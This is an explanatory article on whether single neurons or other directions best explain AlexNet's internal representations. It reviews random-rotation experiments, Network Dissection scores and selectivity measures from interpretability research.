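# Whether individual neurons are a good basis for explaining AlexNet's representations

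## What is a neuron in AlexNet, and what would make neurons a good basis?

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it, and in 2012 it won the annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest supplied 1.2 million of them for training. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Much of the early research on what trained networks learn used AlexNet.

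AlexNet turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. A neuron supplies one number in a list, which makes it the obvious unit for explaining these representations. Some researchers favour neurons because many of them respond to things people can recognise. Others think the information lies along directions that combine many neurons, and that a single neuron is often a poor guide to it.

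### The layers of AlexNet

A neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by weights, adds the products and passes the total *x* through a fixed function (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). AlexNet's function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, *x*), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a toy layer of three neurons whose inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and its output is zero. The layer's output is (0.67, 1.57, 0).

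In a fully connected layer, such as this toy one, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, the weights form filters that each cover only a small patch of the image. The network slides each filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights throughout. The results from one filter form a map, called a channel. In the example in Georgia Tech's *L8 Conv Pooling*, a 5 × 5 pixel filter slides over a 32 × 32 pixel colour image and produces a map of 28 × 28 numbers.

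Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call a whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the channel's map. Krizhevsky and colleagues count positions, which is why they give AlexNet 650,000 neurons. By their count, conv3, the third convolutional layer, has 64,896 neurons (384 channels at 13 × 13 positions each). Most work on interpretation counts channels, which gives conv3 384 neurons. From here on, neuron and unit both mean a channel.

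AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected ones, fc6 to fc8 (some papers write fc1 to fc3). According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, conv1 uses 11 × 11 filters and moves them four pixels at a time, conv2 uses 5 × 5 filters, and conv3 to conv5 use 3 × 3. Max-pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5, and shrinks each channel's map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. ReLU follows every layer except fc8, which has 1,000 neurons that each output the score for one category.

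Studies of "AlexNet" do not all use the same network. The 2012 original ran on two graphics processors, each holding half of the channels, and the filters of conv2, conv4 and conv5 took input only from the half on their own processor. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, merged the two halves into one column and adjusted the number of filters. Many later studies use the copy in torchvision, the image-model collection of the PyTorch software library. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* includes a note that this copy follows the 2014 paper rather than the 2012 one, but its conv4 has 256 channels where Krizhevsky lists 384.

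| Layer | Filter | 2012 original | 2014 single column | torchvision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 × 11 | 96 | 64 | 64 |
| conv2 | 5 × 5 | 256 | 192 | 192 |
| conv3 | 3 × 3 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| conv4 | 3 × 3 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| conv5 | 3 × 3 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| fc6 | all inputs | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| fc7 | all inputs | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| fc8 | all inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

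PyTorch describes its architecture as "slightly different from the original one". The difference is slight for recognition but matters more for neuron counts, since ten neurons are about a tenth of conv1 in the original and nearly a sixth of it in torchvision. Dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's neurons at each training step, is also applied at different points. Krizhevsky and colleagues applied it to fc6 and fc7, whereas PyTorch's code applies it to the pooled output of conv5 and to fc6, but not to fc7.

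All three versions were trained on ImageNet, and the torchvision copy's top prediction is correct for 56.5% of ImageNet's validation images. Other researchers have trained the same architecture on photographs of scenes. Those networks have different weights, so findings about their neurons may not apply to the ImageNet versions.

### Activation vectors, directions and bases

The activation vector **a** of a layer, which some papers call an embedding, is the list of all the layer's neuron values for one image. In fc6 it has 4,096 entries. In a convolutional layer, one can write a separate vector for each image position, so conv3 yields 169 vectors of 384 entries per image.

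A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, given by a list of weights **v**, one per neuron, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. The value of **a** along **v** is the weighted sum **v**·**a**. For the toy layer with output (0.67, 1.57, 0), the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.40 + 1.26 = 1.66. A single neuron is a direction with one non-zero weight. For example, (1, 0, 0) gives 0.67, the output of the first neuron.

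A basis is a set of directions in which one can write every activation vector of the layer. The neurons form one, and there are endlessly many others. To pass from the neuron basis to another with mutually perpendicular directions, multiply by a matrix:

**a**′ = *Q***a**, where *Q* is orthogonal, meaning *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

*Q* rotates or reflects the activation vectors without stretching them. The distance between two images' vectors **a** and **b** stays the same, because |*Q***a** − *Q***b**|² = (**a** − **b**)ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Q*(**a** − **b**) = |**a** − **b**|². A linear classifier that computes the score **w**·**a** gives the same score on the transformed vector *Q***a** if its weights are changed to *Q***w**. Similarly, a following layer with weights *W* computes the same result if its weights are changed to *WQ*ᵀ, since *W***a** = (*WQ*ᵀ)(*Q***a**).

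Suppose a researcher shows that images of dogs lie close together in fc7, or that a linear classifier can pick them out there. Either result would still hold after any rotation of fc7's activation space, so neither is evidence for or against neurons as the units of explanation.

### Why the neuron axes might still be special

Rotation preserves distances, and it preserves weighted sums if the weights are rotated too, but it can change the result of ReLU. Suppose two neurons have the totals (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), which still has the negative value that ReLU should have removed. Rotating clockwise instead gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, and in AlexNet those axes are the neurons.

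Max-pooling has the same property. If two neighbouring positions have the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), pooling each neuron separately gives (1, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees anticlockwise, pooling, and rotating back gives (1, 0) instead. Dropout also acts neuron by neuron during training. In fc8, which has no ReLU after it, the labels fix the axes because training ties each output to one category.

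*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis of this kind privileged, meaning that something in the architecture sets its directions apart from all others. A word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word, has no privileged basis. If one applies any invertible transformation to the list and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model will behave identically but have entirely different axes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single axis of a word embedding means, whereas it does make sense to ask this of a neuron in AlexNet. However, the paper calls a privileged basis only a minimal condition for the question. Such a basis may encourage the things a network detects to line up with neurons, but does not force them to.

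Some evidence suggests that activation functions do encourage alignment with particular axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) found that activation vectors in several networks tend to cluster around the privileged axes. In an appendix, Bird repeats otherwise identical tests with random axes and with the standard axes, and only the privileged axes give a signal. Changing the activation function so that it acts along other axes also changes the alignment, which suggests that the function causes it. These results come from other networks, including a small one that reconstructs handwritten digits, so they make alignment with neurons plausible in AlexNet but don't establish its extent.

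ReLU singles out the neuron axes, but not their order or scale. Shuffling a layer's neurons, or multiplying one of them by a positive number, doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights compensate. So "neuron 57 of fc6" identifies a neuron only within one particular trained copy of AlexNet.

### Local and distributed codes

Even if activations line up with neurons to some degree, a concept might occupy one neuron or many. Cognitive scientists have debated the same question about brains for decades. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, gives the usual definitions. In a local code, each neuron represents one thing on its own. In a distributed code, a pattern over several neurons represents each thing, and each neuron helps represent more than one. One can therefore interpret a neuron in a local code without looking at the others, whereas a neuron's activity in a distributed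 code means little without knowing the activity of the others.

Roy also argues that a unit can respond to many things and still have a plain meaning. In a well-known model of reading, which has units for letter strokes, letters and words, the unit for a given letter responds to every word that contains it, and each word involves many letter units. The code looks distributed at the level of words, yet each letter unit still stands for one letter. By the same reasoning, a conv3 neuron that detects curves might fire for wheels, cups and dogs' ears and be just as easy to interpret. A neuron's response to many categories is therefore weak evidence against a local code, at least until someone has looked for a simpler feature that the categories share. A local code can also have several neurons that stand for the same thing.

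Roy's criterion is easier to apply to the reading model than to AlexNet, because the reading model's designers labelled its units. Nobody labelled the neurons in AlexNet's middle layers, so whether they have a meaning on their own has to be tested empirically.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Whether things are unrelated can be a matter of judgement. Roy mentions a human brain cell that fired for a spider and a snake but for no other animal, and an observer could count those as two things or one (small frightening creatures). When the things are unrelated, the neuron's activity does not reveal which of them is in the image. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that we therefore can't explain a network by examining each neuron in turn. According to the post, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image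 or text models has found polysemantic ones.

Superposition is one proposed explanation. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a layer representing more features than it has neurons, along directions that are only almost perpendicular. Each feature then causes a little false activity along the directions of others. If most features are absent from most images, such collisions are rare, and ReLU can filter out some of what remains. (Evidence on superposition, and on the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to undo it, comes later.)

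Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose two neurons rest at (1, 1), a dog moves them to (2, 2) and a car moves them to (2, 0). The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation rises for both dogs and cars. But the two neurons represent only two features, and the features' directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate dogs from cars. In a layer with superposition, no rotation could separate all the features, because there are more features than neurons and a layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions.

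### Five tests of a basis

AlexNet applies ReLU to each neuron separately, but this doesn't mean that people should explain the network one neuron at a time. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) judge bases for an ImageNet-trained AlexNet by completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the network's function, and interpretability, which is how understandable the explanation is to people. Their experiments on AlexNet break these two criteria into five tests.

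A good basis has interpretable directions. Someone who looks at the images with the highest values along one direction should be able to say what they have in common, and the description should hold for new images. Researchers score this in several ways, such as measuring overlap with labelled concepts or asking volunteers, and the scores can disagree.

A few directions of a good basis should also cover most of what the layer does. This is usually measured by explained variance, the share of the layer's total variance that lies along a chosen set of directions. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, one direction **v** accounts for the share **v**ᵀ*C***v** / tr(*C*). The shares of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 100%, so such bases differ only in how many directions they need to reach a given share. For example, if two neurons each have variance 1 and their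 correlation is 0.9, either neuron alone covers 50% of the variance, while the direction halfway between them covers 95%. Neurons that rise and fall together are therefore an inefficient basis.

Removing a direction in a good basis should change the network's behaviour. Removing a direction **v** means subtracting the part of each activation vector **a** that lies along it, leaving **a** − (**v**·**a**)**v**, and then running the rest of the network. When **v** is a neuron, this means setting its output to zero. Feucht and Bau describe such an experiment on a scene-trained VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet. Removing a single "snow" neuron reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Dey and colleagues remove directions cumulatively, in order of explained variance, and record how quickly AlexNet's accuracy drops.

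If neurons are a good basis, they should score better than arbitrary directions. The natural control is to draw *Q* at random, treat its rows as if they were neurons, and repeat the measurement. If random directions are just as readable, the readability is a property of the layer as a whole rather than of its neurons in particular.

The same directions should recur when the network is retrained from a different random start. Otherwise an explanation describes only one copy of AlexNet, not what AlexNet generally learns from ImageNet. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so comparing two copies has to start with finding the best match in one copy for each neuron in the other.

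A basis can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along a second, and the next layer uses only the second. The first direction holds 99% of the variance, but removing it doesn't affect the next layer. Principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance for their number, have the best coverage by definition, but they aren't chosen to be readable. A neuron that detects dogs cleanly is readable, but removing it hardly matters if ten others do the same. A network might also learn the same overall set of directions in every training run but split them among its neurons differently each time, so that a group of neurons recurs even though no single neuron does.

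## Are the neuron directions more meaningful than other directions?

Random directions are the simplest rivals to neurons. Two research groups tested whether AlexNet's neurons are any more readable, and came to opposite conclusions.

### Judging random directions by eye

A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the images that excite it most and look for what they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this works any better for neurons than for other directions. They drew a random direction **v** and picked the images with the largest **v**·**a**, rather than those with the largest value for one neuron. The networks had not trained on any of these images.

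They began with a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one neuron, the top digits shared a rounded lower stroke, and for another, a straight diagonal one. The top digits for random directions also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left. Some descriptions of both neurons and random directions needed an "or". One neuron responded to a round upper stroke or a straight lower one, and one random direction to a straight upper stroke or a round lower one.

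They then repeated the comparison on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet's validation photographs. Again, the top images for a neuron seemed to belong together, as did those for a random direction. They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that "it is the space, rather than the individual units, that contains the semantic information".

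However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. They report no score and no ratings by other people, and show only a few rows of images for each kind of direction. They also don't name the AlexNet layer they used, although they say their finding is about high layers.

Looking at top images can also make a direction seem more specific than it is. Suppose a layer has two neurons, every dog photograph has the activation vector (3, 1), and every car photograph has (1, 3). The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 3.0 for dogs and 2.6 for cars. Its top images are all dogs, so it looks like a dog detector, but it responds almost as strongly to cars. For this reason, many directions will have coherent top images in a layer that groups similar images. Szegedy and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

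### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. The method rates each neuron in a convolutional layer by how well it marks the pixels that show some concept.

The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of labelled images. It has 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but the scene and texture labels cover whole images. A pixel can have several labels. One on a black cat's leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

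The method first runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's value at every position. It then sets a threshold for that neuron so that only 0.5% of its values across the dataset are higher. In conv5, where each image has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, this keeps less than one position per image on average. Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron with generally large values gets no advantage.

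A 13 × 13 map is much coarser than the image, so the method next enlarges it to the resolution of the labels. It uses bilinear interpolation, so a point halfway between values of 2 and 6 gets the value 4. The pixels that reach the threshold form the neuron's mask.

Finally, the method compares the mask with the pixels labelled as each concept. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept, summed over images) / (pixels in either, summed over images).

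Suppose there are only two images and the concept is "lamp". In the first image, the mask covers 12 pixels and the lamp covers 10, and they overlap on 6 pixels. The intersection is 6 and the union is 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second image has other labelled objects but no lamp, and the mask covers 4 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 4. The score is (6 + 0) / (16 + 4) = 0.30.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04. If a neuron exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. To rate a whole layer, they count the distinct concepts its neurons detect, so ten grass detectors count as one.

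A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient for small or rare concepts and strict for widespread ones. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels. If the concept also covers 0.5% of them, the neuron passes when about 8% of its mask falls on the concept. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels, about 81% of the mask has to fall on it, and even a mask entirely inside the concept scores only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

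Human raters also checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They looked at 15 images for each neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The table gives the number of neurons for which people had found a valid description. The last two columns cover only these neurons and show how often raters accepted a description written by a person and one produced by Network Dissection.

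| Layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are fairly good in conv5 and poor in conv1, where Broden's colours and textures often fail to capture what a neuron responds to. Human raters could describe about three quarters of the conv5 neurons, which is evidence that many of them are readable. But they didn't rate random directions, so the table doesn't show that neurons are more readable than other directions.

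### How many detectors AlexNet has

MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, published counts for individual layers online. The page *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is for conv3 of an AlexNet after about 300,000 steps of training on Places205, and *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is for conv5 after 2.4 million steps. About 39% of the conv5 neurons therefore count as detectors, including six for trees and five for grass. The best car detector has an IoU of 0.19, while the tree detectors range from 0.04 to 0.06.

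The number of detectors alone can be misleading. Conv4 of a barely trained network has 166 detectors among its 384 neurons, a larger share than in either of the trained layers above, but they cover only 20 concepts, according to MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The highest-scoring neurons in this conv4 layer all have the label "grass". Counting distinct concepts keeps such repetition from raising a layer's score.

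Bau and colleagues give the counts for each layer of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. Its conv5 has fewer distinct detectors than the conv5 of the Places205 network, which has fewer than that of a network trained on Places365, a similar collection with 365 kinds of scene. They suggest that scene training favours object detectors because a scene contains several objects, so detecting beds, for example, helps a network recognise bedrooms. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and scene photographs together, 110 of the 384 conv3 units match a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04, covering 40 concepts in total, much like the network trained on Places205 alone.

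In both the ImageNet and Places205 networks, colour and texture detectors dominate conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors appear by conv5. Examples from the ImageNet network include detectors for red in conv1, woven texture in conv2, animal muzzles in conv4 and wheels in conv5. The examples from conv5 of the Places205 network are detectors for beds, cars and mountains.

The training set also affects what a particular neuron detects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer follow-up, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, 139 kept detecting the same concept. Others changed, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls. When they continued training a scene network on ImageNet, 135 neurons kept their concept.

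### Rotating the basis

If Szegedy and colleagues were right, rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts have detectors but not the number of concepts that have them. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. They drew a random rotation *Q*, multiplied the activation vector at each position by it, and ran Network Dissection on the 256 new values as if they were neurons.

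The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. If the neurons had covered 60 concepts, for example, the random directions would have covered 12.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes gradually. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns by various angles in 128 mutually perpendicular planes. The partial rotation *Q*ᵅ makes each turn by a fraction α of its full angle, so a 90-degree turn becomes an 18-degree turn at α = 0.2. They tested α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The number of distinct detectors fell as the axes moved further from the neurons, so the loss isn't peculiar to the final set of random axes.

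Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change what the layer can do, since the next layer's weights can compensate. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365 with 50.3% accuracy, froze it up to the pooled output of conv5, and retrained fc6 to fc8 from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its interpretable axes and still be almost as useful for classification.

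The first rotation experiment used a network trained on scenes, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had used one trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied full rotations to two versions of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, and repeated the measurement ten times. The number of distinct detectors fell in both networks, but it fell further in the Places365 network, which they attribute to that network having more detectors to begin with.

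Some rotated directions were still meaningful. On the CSAIL page for conv4 after a full rotation, 49 of 384 directions match a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04. They cover 17 concepts, including trees, skyscrapers, roads and cars. Many of the 49 are labeled "grid", with scores as high as 0.17. This could happen if a few neurons that respond strongly to grids dominated many of the random mixtures, but the page doesn't test that explanation.

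Zhou and colleagues also compared the best neuron for each of five concepts with the best of the random directions. For most of the concepts, the neuron was better by IoU and by how its top images looked. But the top images for a random direction that matched heads looked highly consistent, and its poorer match was visible only in the score over the whole dataset. This helps explain how Szegedy and colleagues could find random directions as meaningful as neurons, because a few top images can look equally coherent for two directions that differ in how well they match a concept.

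### Training choices affect the alignment

ReLU acts on each neuron separately in all of these networks, but the neurons are more readable in some than in others. Bau and colleagues trained several variants of the Places205 AlexNet to see what else affects readability. Three copies that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. A copy without dropout had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors.

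Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread during training, had a stronger effect. It considerably reduced the number of distinct detectors, even though accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the ordinary copies. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This is an untested intuition, and it isn't obviously right, since batch normalisation also acts on neurons one at a time. Still, the result shows that training alone, with no rotation afterwards, can produce an AlexNet that classifies scenes equally well with far fewer readable neurons.

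The number of neurons matters too. Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from an AlexNet, widened conv5 from 256 neurons to 768, and trained the network on Places365. Accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than for the standard network, but conv5 had many more distinct detectors. This would be expected if concepts had been sharing neurons in the narrower layer, though removing the other layers may also have contributed. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that detecting more of them may not help it recognise scenes.

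### What the score leaves out

Network Dissection can only find concepts that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something a neuron might detect but the method would miss. It might also miss a neuron that detects only the legs of wooden stools, because the neuron's mask would cover too little of the region labelled "chair". These gaps probably explain part of why people could describe three quarters of conv5 neurons, while only about 40% count as detectors. They are less likely to explain the effect of rotation, since there's no obvious reason why random mixtures of neurons would be more likely than single neurons to detect concepts that Broden lacks.

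The score also ignores 99.5% of each neuron's range of values, and a different threshold can produce a different label. Zhou and colleagues describe two neurons that match paintings and horses at the usual threshold. When they lowered the threshold to include weaker responses, both neurons best matched the colour brown. "Horse detector" is a fair summary of when the neuron is most active, but not of what its value means in general. The next layer also receives the weaker values.

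A neuron labeled with one concept may also respond to others. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Bau and colleagues found a neuron trained on scenes that marked both horses and dogs, and another that marked white ellipsoids and jets. Their method keeps only one label per neuron, so it can count a polysemantic neuron as a detector of a single concept. Selectivity studies measure these extra responses directly, and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports high false-alarm rates for supposed object detectors.

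The rotation results also apply only to convolutional layers, because the method needs a map of activations to compare with the labelled pixels. The fully connected layers have no such map, and their neurons may be harder to interpret. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in layers fc6 and fc7 of an image classifier tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one fc6 neuron, the paper's method repeatedly generated an image that combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. If Szegedy and colleagues worked on a fully connected layer of AlexNet, the choice of layer could explain part of their disagreement with Bau and colleagues.

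### Random directions are weak rivals

Bau and colleagues framed their experiment as a choice between two hypotheses. Either most directions in a layer are readable, or readable directions are unusual and training aligns them with neurons. The 80% drop is strong evidence against the first hypothesis for conv5. It is consistent with the second, but also with some neurons being readable while the most readable directions aren't aligned with neurons.

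A random direction in conv5 mixes all 256 neurons, with a typical weight of 1/√256, or about 0.06. If the layer has a perfect dog direction that combines ten neurons, the cosine of the angle between that direction and a random one will also typically be about 0.06, whereas identical directions have a cosine of 1. Even the closest of the 256 directions in a random rotation will usually have a cosine of only about 0.2, so the rotation would almost certainly miss the dog direction, however useful that direction was.

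The gradual rotation has the same limitation. There are 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 independent ways to begin turning 256 axes, and the experiment followed one random path. The count of detectors fell along that path, but it might rise along a path chosen to lead towards better directions. Likewise, Zhou and colleagues compared neurons with the "best" linear combinations in a randomly rotated basis, rather than the best that a search could find.

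Researchers who favour directions over neurons generally mean specially chosen directions rather than random ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that dimensionality reduction, which looks for a small number of directions that summarise the activations, often finds combinations of neurons that encode single features. The paper treats this as evidence that directions are the basic unit. Such combinations could exist even if nearly every random combination were impossible to interpret.

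Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection will not identify a group of neurons that jointly represent a concept. A test for such groups would have to learn which neurons to combine for each concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) say in a later paper on the method, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, that it relies on interpretable neurons emerging during training. For AlexNet's conv5, the rotation experiment is a good reason to examine individual neurons before random combinations, but a neuron that passes the 0.04 cut-off may still detect its concept less well than a well-chosen combination would.

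## How selective is a single neuron in AlexNet?

Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to one category and not to others. A neuron that Network Dissection labels "horse" may also respond to many other things. Researchers measure selectivity in several ways, and the same AlexNet neuron can look like a near-perfect object detector on one measure and a poor one on another.

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) compared four measures of selectivity on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The same group added more measures in a longer paper, *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran over a million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 233 neurons in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.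 If a neuron's value is zero for one of these photographs, the network classified that photograph correctly without using the neuron.

### Measures of selectivity

The strictest measure is localist selectivity. A neuron is localist for a category if every image in that category excites it more than any image outside the category does. Psychologists sometimes call such a neuron a grandmother cell, after the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Top-class selectivity is a graded version of this measure, defined as the percentage of a category's images that excite the neuron more than every image outside the category, so a localist neuron scores 100%.

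Precision is calculated from only the images that excite a neuron most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues argued in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) that networks trained to recognise scenes learn to detect objects without being taught to. They showed people each neuron's top 60 images and called the neuron an object detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of thing. Gale and colleagues replaced the human raters with ImageNet's labels, and used the top 100 images in the first paper and mainly the top 60 in the second.

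Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares averages:

CCMAS = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*),

where *m* is the neuron's mean value for images of one category and *r* is its mean for all other images. If the two means are equal, the score is 0. If the neuron is silent for everything outside the category, the score is 1. A score of 0.85 means that *m* is about 12 times *r*.

A neuron can score high on both precision and CCMAS and still be a bad detector. Suppose there are 1,000 categories with 700 images each, and a neuron's activation is 90 for 60 of the monarch butterfly images, 30 for 7,000 images of other things, and 0 for the rest. Its top 60 images are all monarchs, so its precision is 100%. Its mean activation is 7.7 for monarchs and 0.3 for other images, which gives a CCMAS of 0.93. But it doesn't respond to 91% of the monarch images, and fewer than 1% of the images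 it responds to are monarchs.

CCMAS can also be too low. If a neuron has the value 0.9 for every monarch and 0.8 for every other image, it separates monarchs perfectly, but its CCMAS is only 0.1 / 1.7 = 0.06.

### Results for the hidden layers

Gale and colleagues found no localist neurons in conv5, fc6 or fc7. The table gives the mean scores for each layer. The last column is the mean CCMAS for the category with the second-highest average response.

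| Layer | Top-class selectivity | Precision (top 100) | CCMAS | CCMAS, second category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | under 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| fc6 | under 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| fc7 | under 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

CCMAS makes the fully connected layers look very selective. In fc7, 1,487 neurons scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 90%. The hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had a precision of 11%. Scores are high partly because these neurons have zero activation for many images, which keeps *r* small, so several categories can have a high CCMAS for the same neuron. Neuron 0 of fc7 scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common category among its top images.

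The most selective neurons tend to respond to monarch butterflies. Neuron 255 of fc7 has a precision of 97% and a CCMAS of 0.90, but its top-class selectivity is only 8%, the highest in any hidden layer. That 8% means at least one image of something else activated the neuron more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

Neuron 1199 of fc6 is a similar case. Of its top 60 images, 59 are monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75% test for an object detector. But the network correctly recognised 1,241 monarchs, and the 1,182 outside the top 60 are spread over the rest of the neuron's range. The neuron's mean activation for monarchs is 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and its activation is zero for 72 of them. Gale and colleagues show photographs from the bottom, middle and top of this range, and all are recognisable as monarchs.

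The longer paper also uses a measure called informedness, which takes weaker responses into account. It is the share of a category's images that activate the neuron above a given threshold, minus the share of other images that do. At the best threshold, neuron 1199 scores 0.82 out of 1 for monarchs. Even so, about 99% of the images above this threshold are not monarchs. For every neuron tested, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold were from other categories. The longer paper concludes that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers.

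The false-alarm figures make neurons look less selective than they are, because any one category is rare among 1,000. Monarchs make up about one in 580 of the test images. If a neuron passed its threshold for every monarch and for only 5% of other images, 97% of the images that passed would still be false alarms. Later layers could make good use of such a neuron by combining it with others. An informedness of 0.82 therefore shows that neuron 1199 carries a lot of information about monarchs, although "monarch detector" is a poor description of what its activity means.

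The group found the same pattern in neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. One neuron in a scene-trained VGG-16 had a mean activation of 158 for images of buses and 15 for other images. But 47 of the 100 images that activated it most contained no bus, and about half of all the images without buses activated it to some degree.

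Members of the group had earlier found localist neurons in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, when the networks had to store several words at once. They suggested that separate neurons keep the words from blending into an ambiguous pattern. AlexNet identifies only one image at a time, so it may have less need for localist neurons. Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also far smaller, which could instead explain the difference from AlexNet.

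### Images made to excite a neuron

Researchers also study neurons by generating images that activate them strongly, a technique called activation maximisation. Gale and colleagues generated the images with a second network, adjusting its inputs to make the AlexNet neuron's value high while keeping the images realistic and varied. For each neuron, they showed a grid of 100 images to five or six volunteers, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

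| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Answers matching the category of the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

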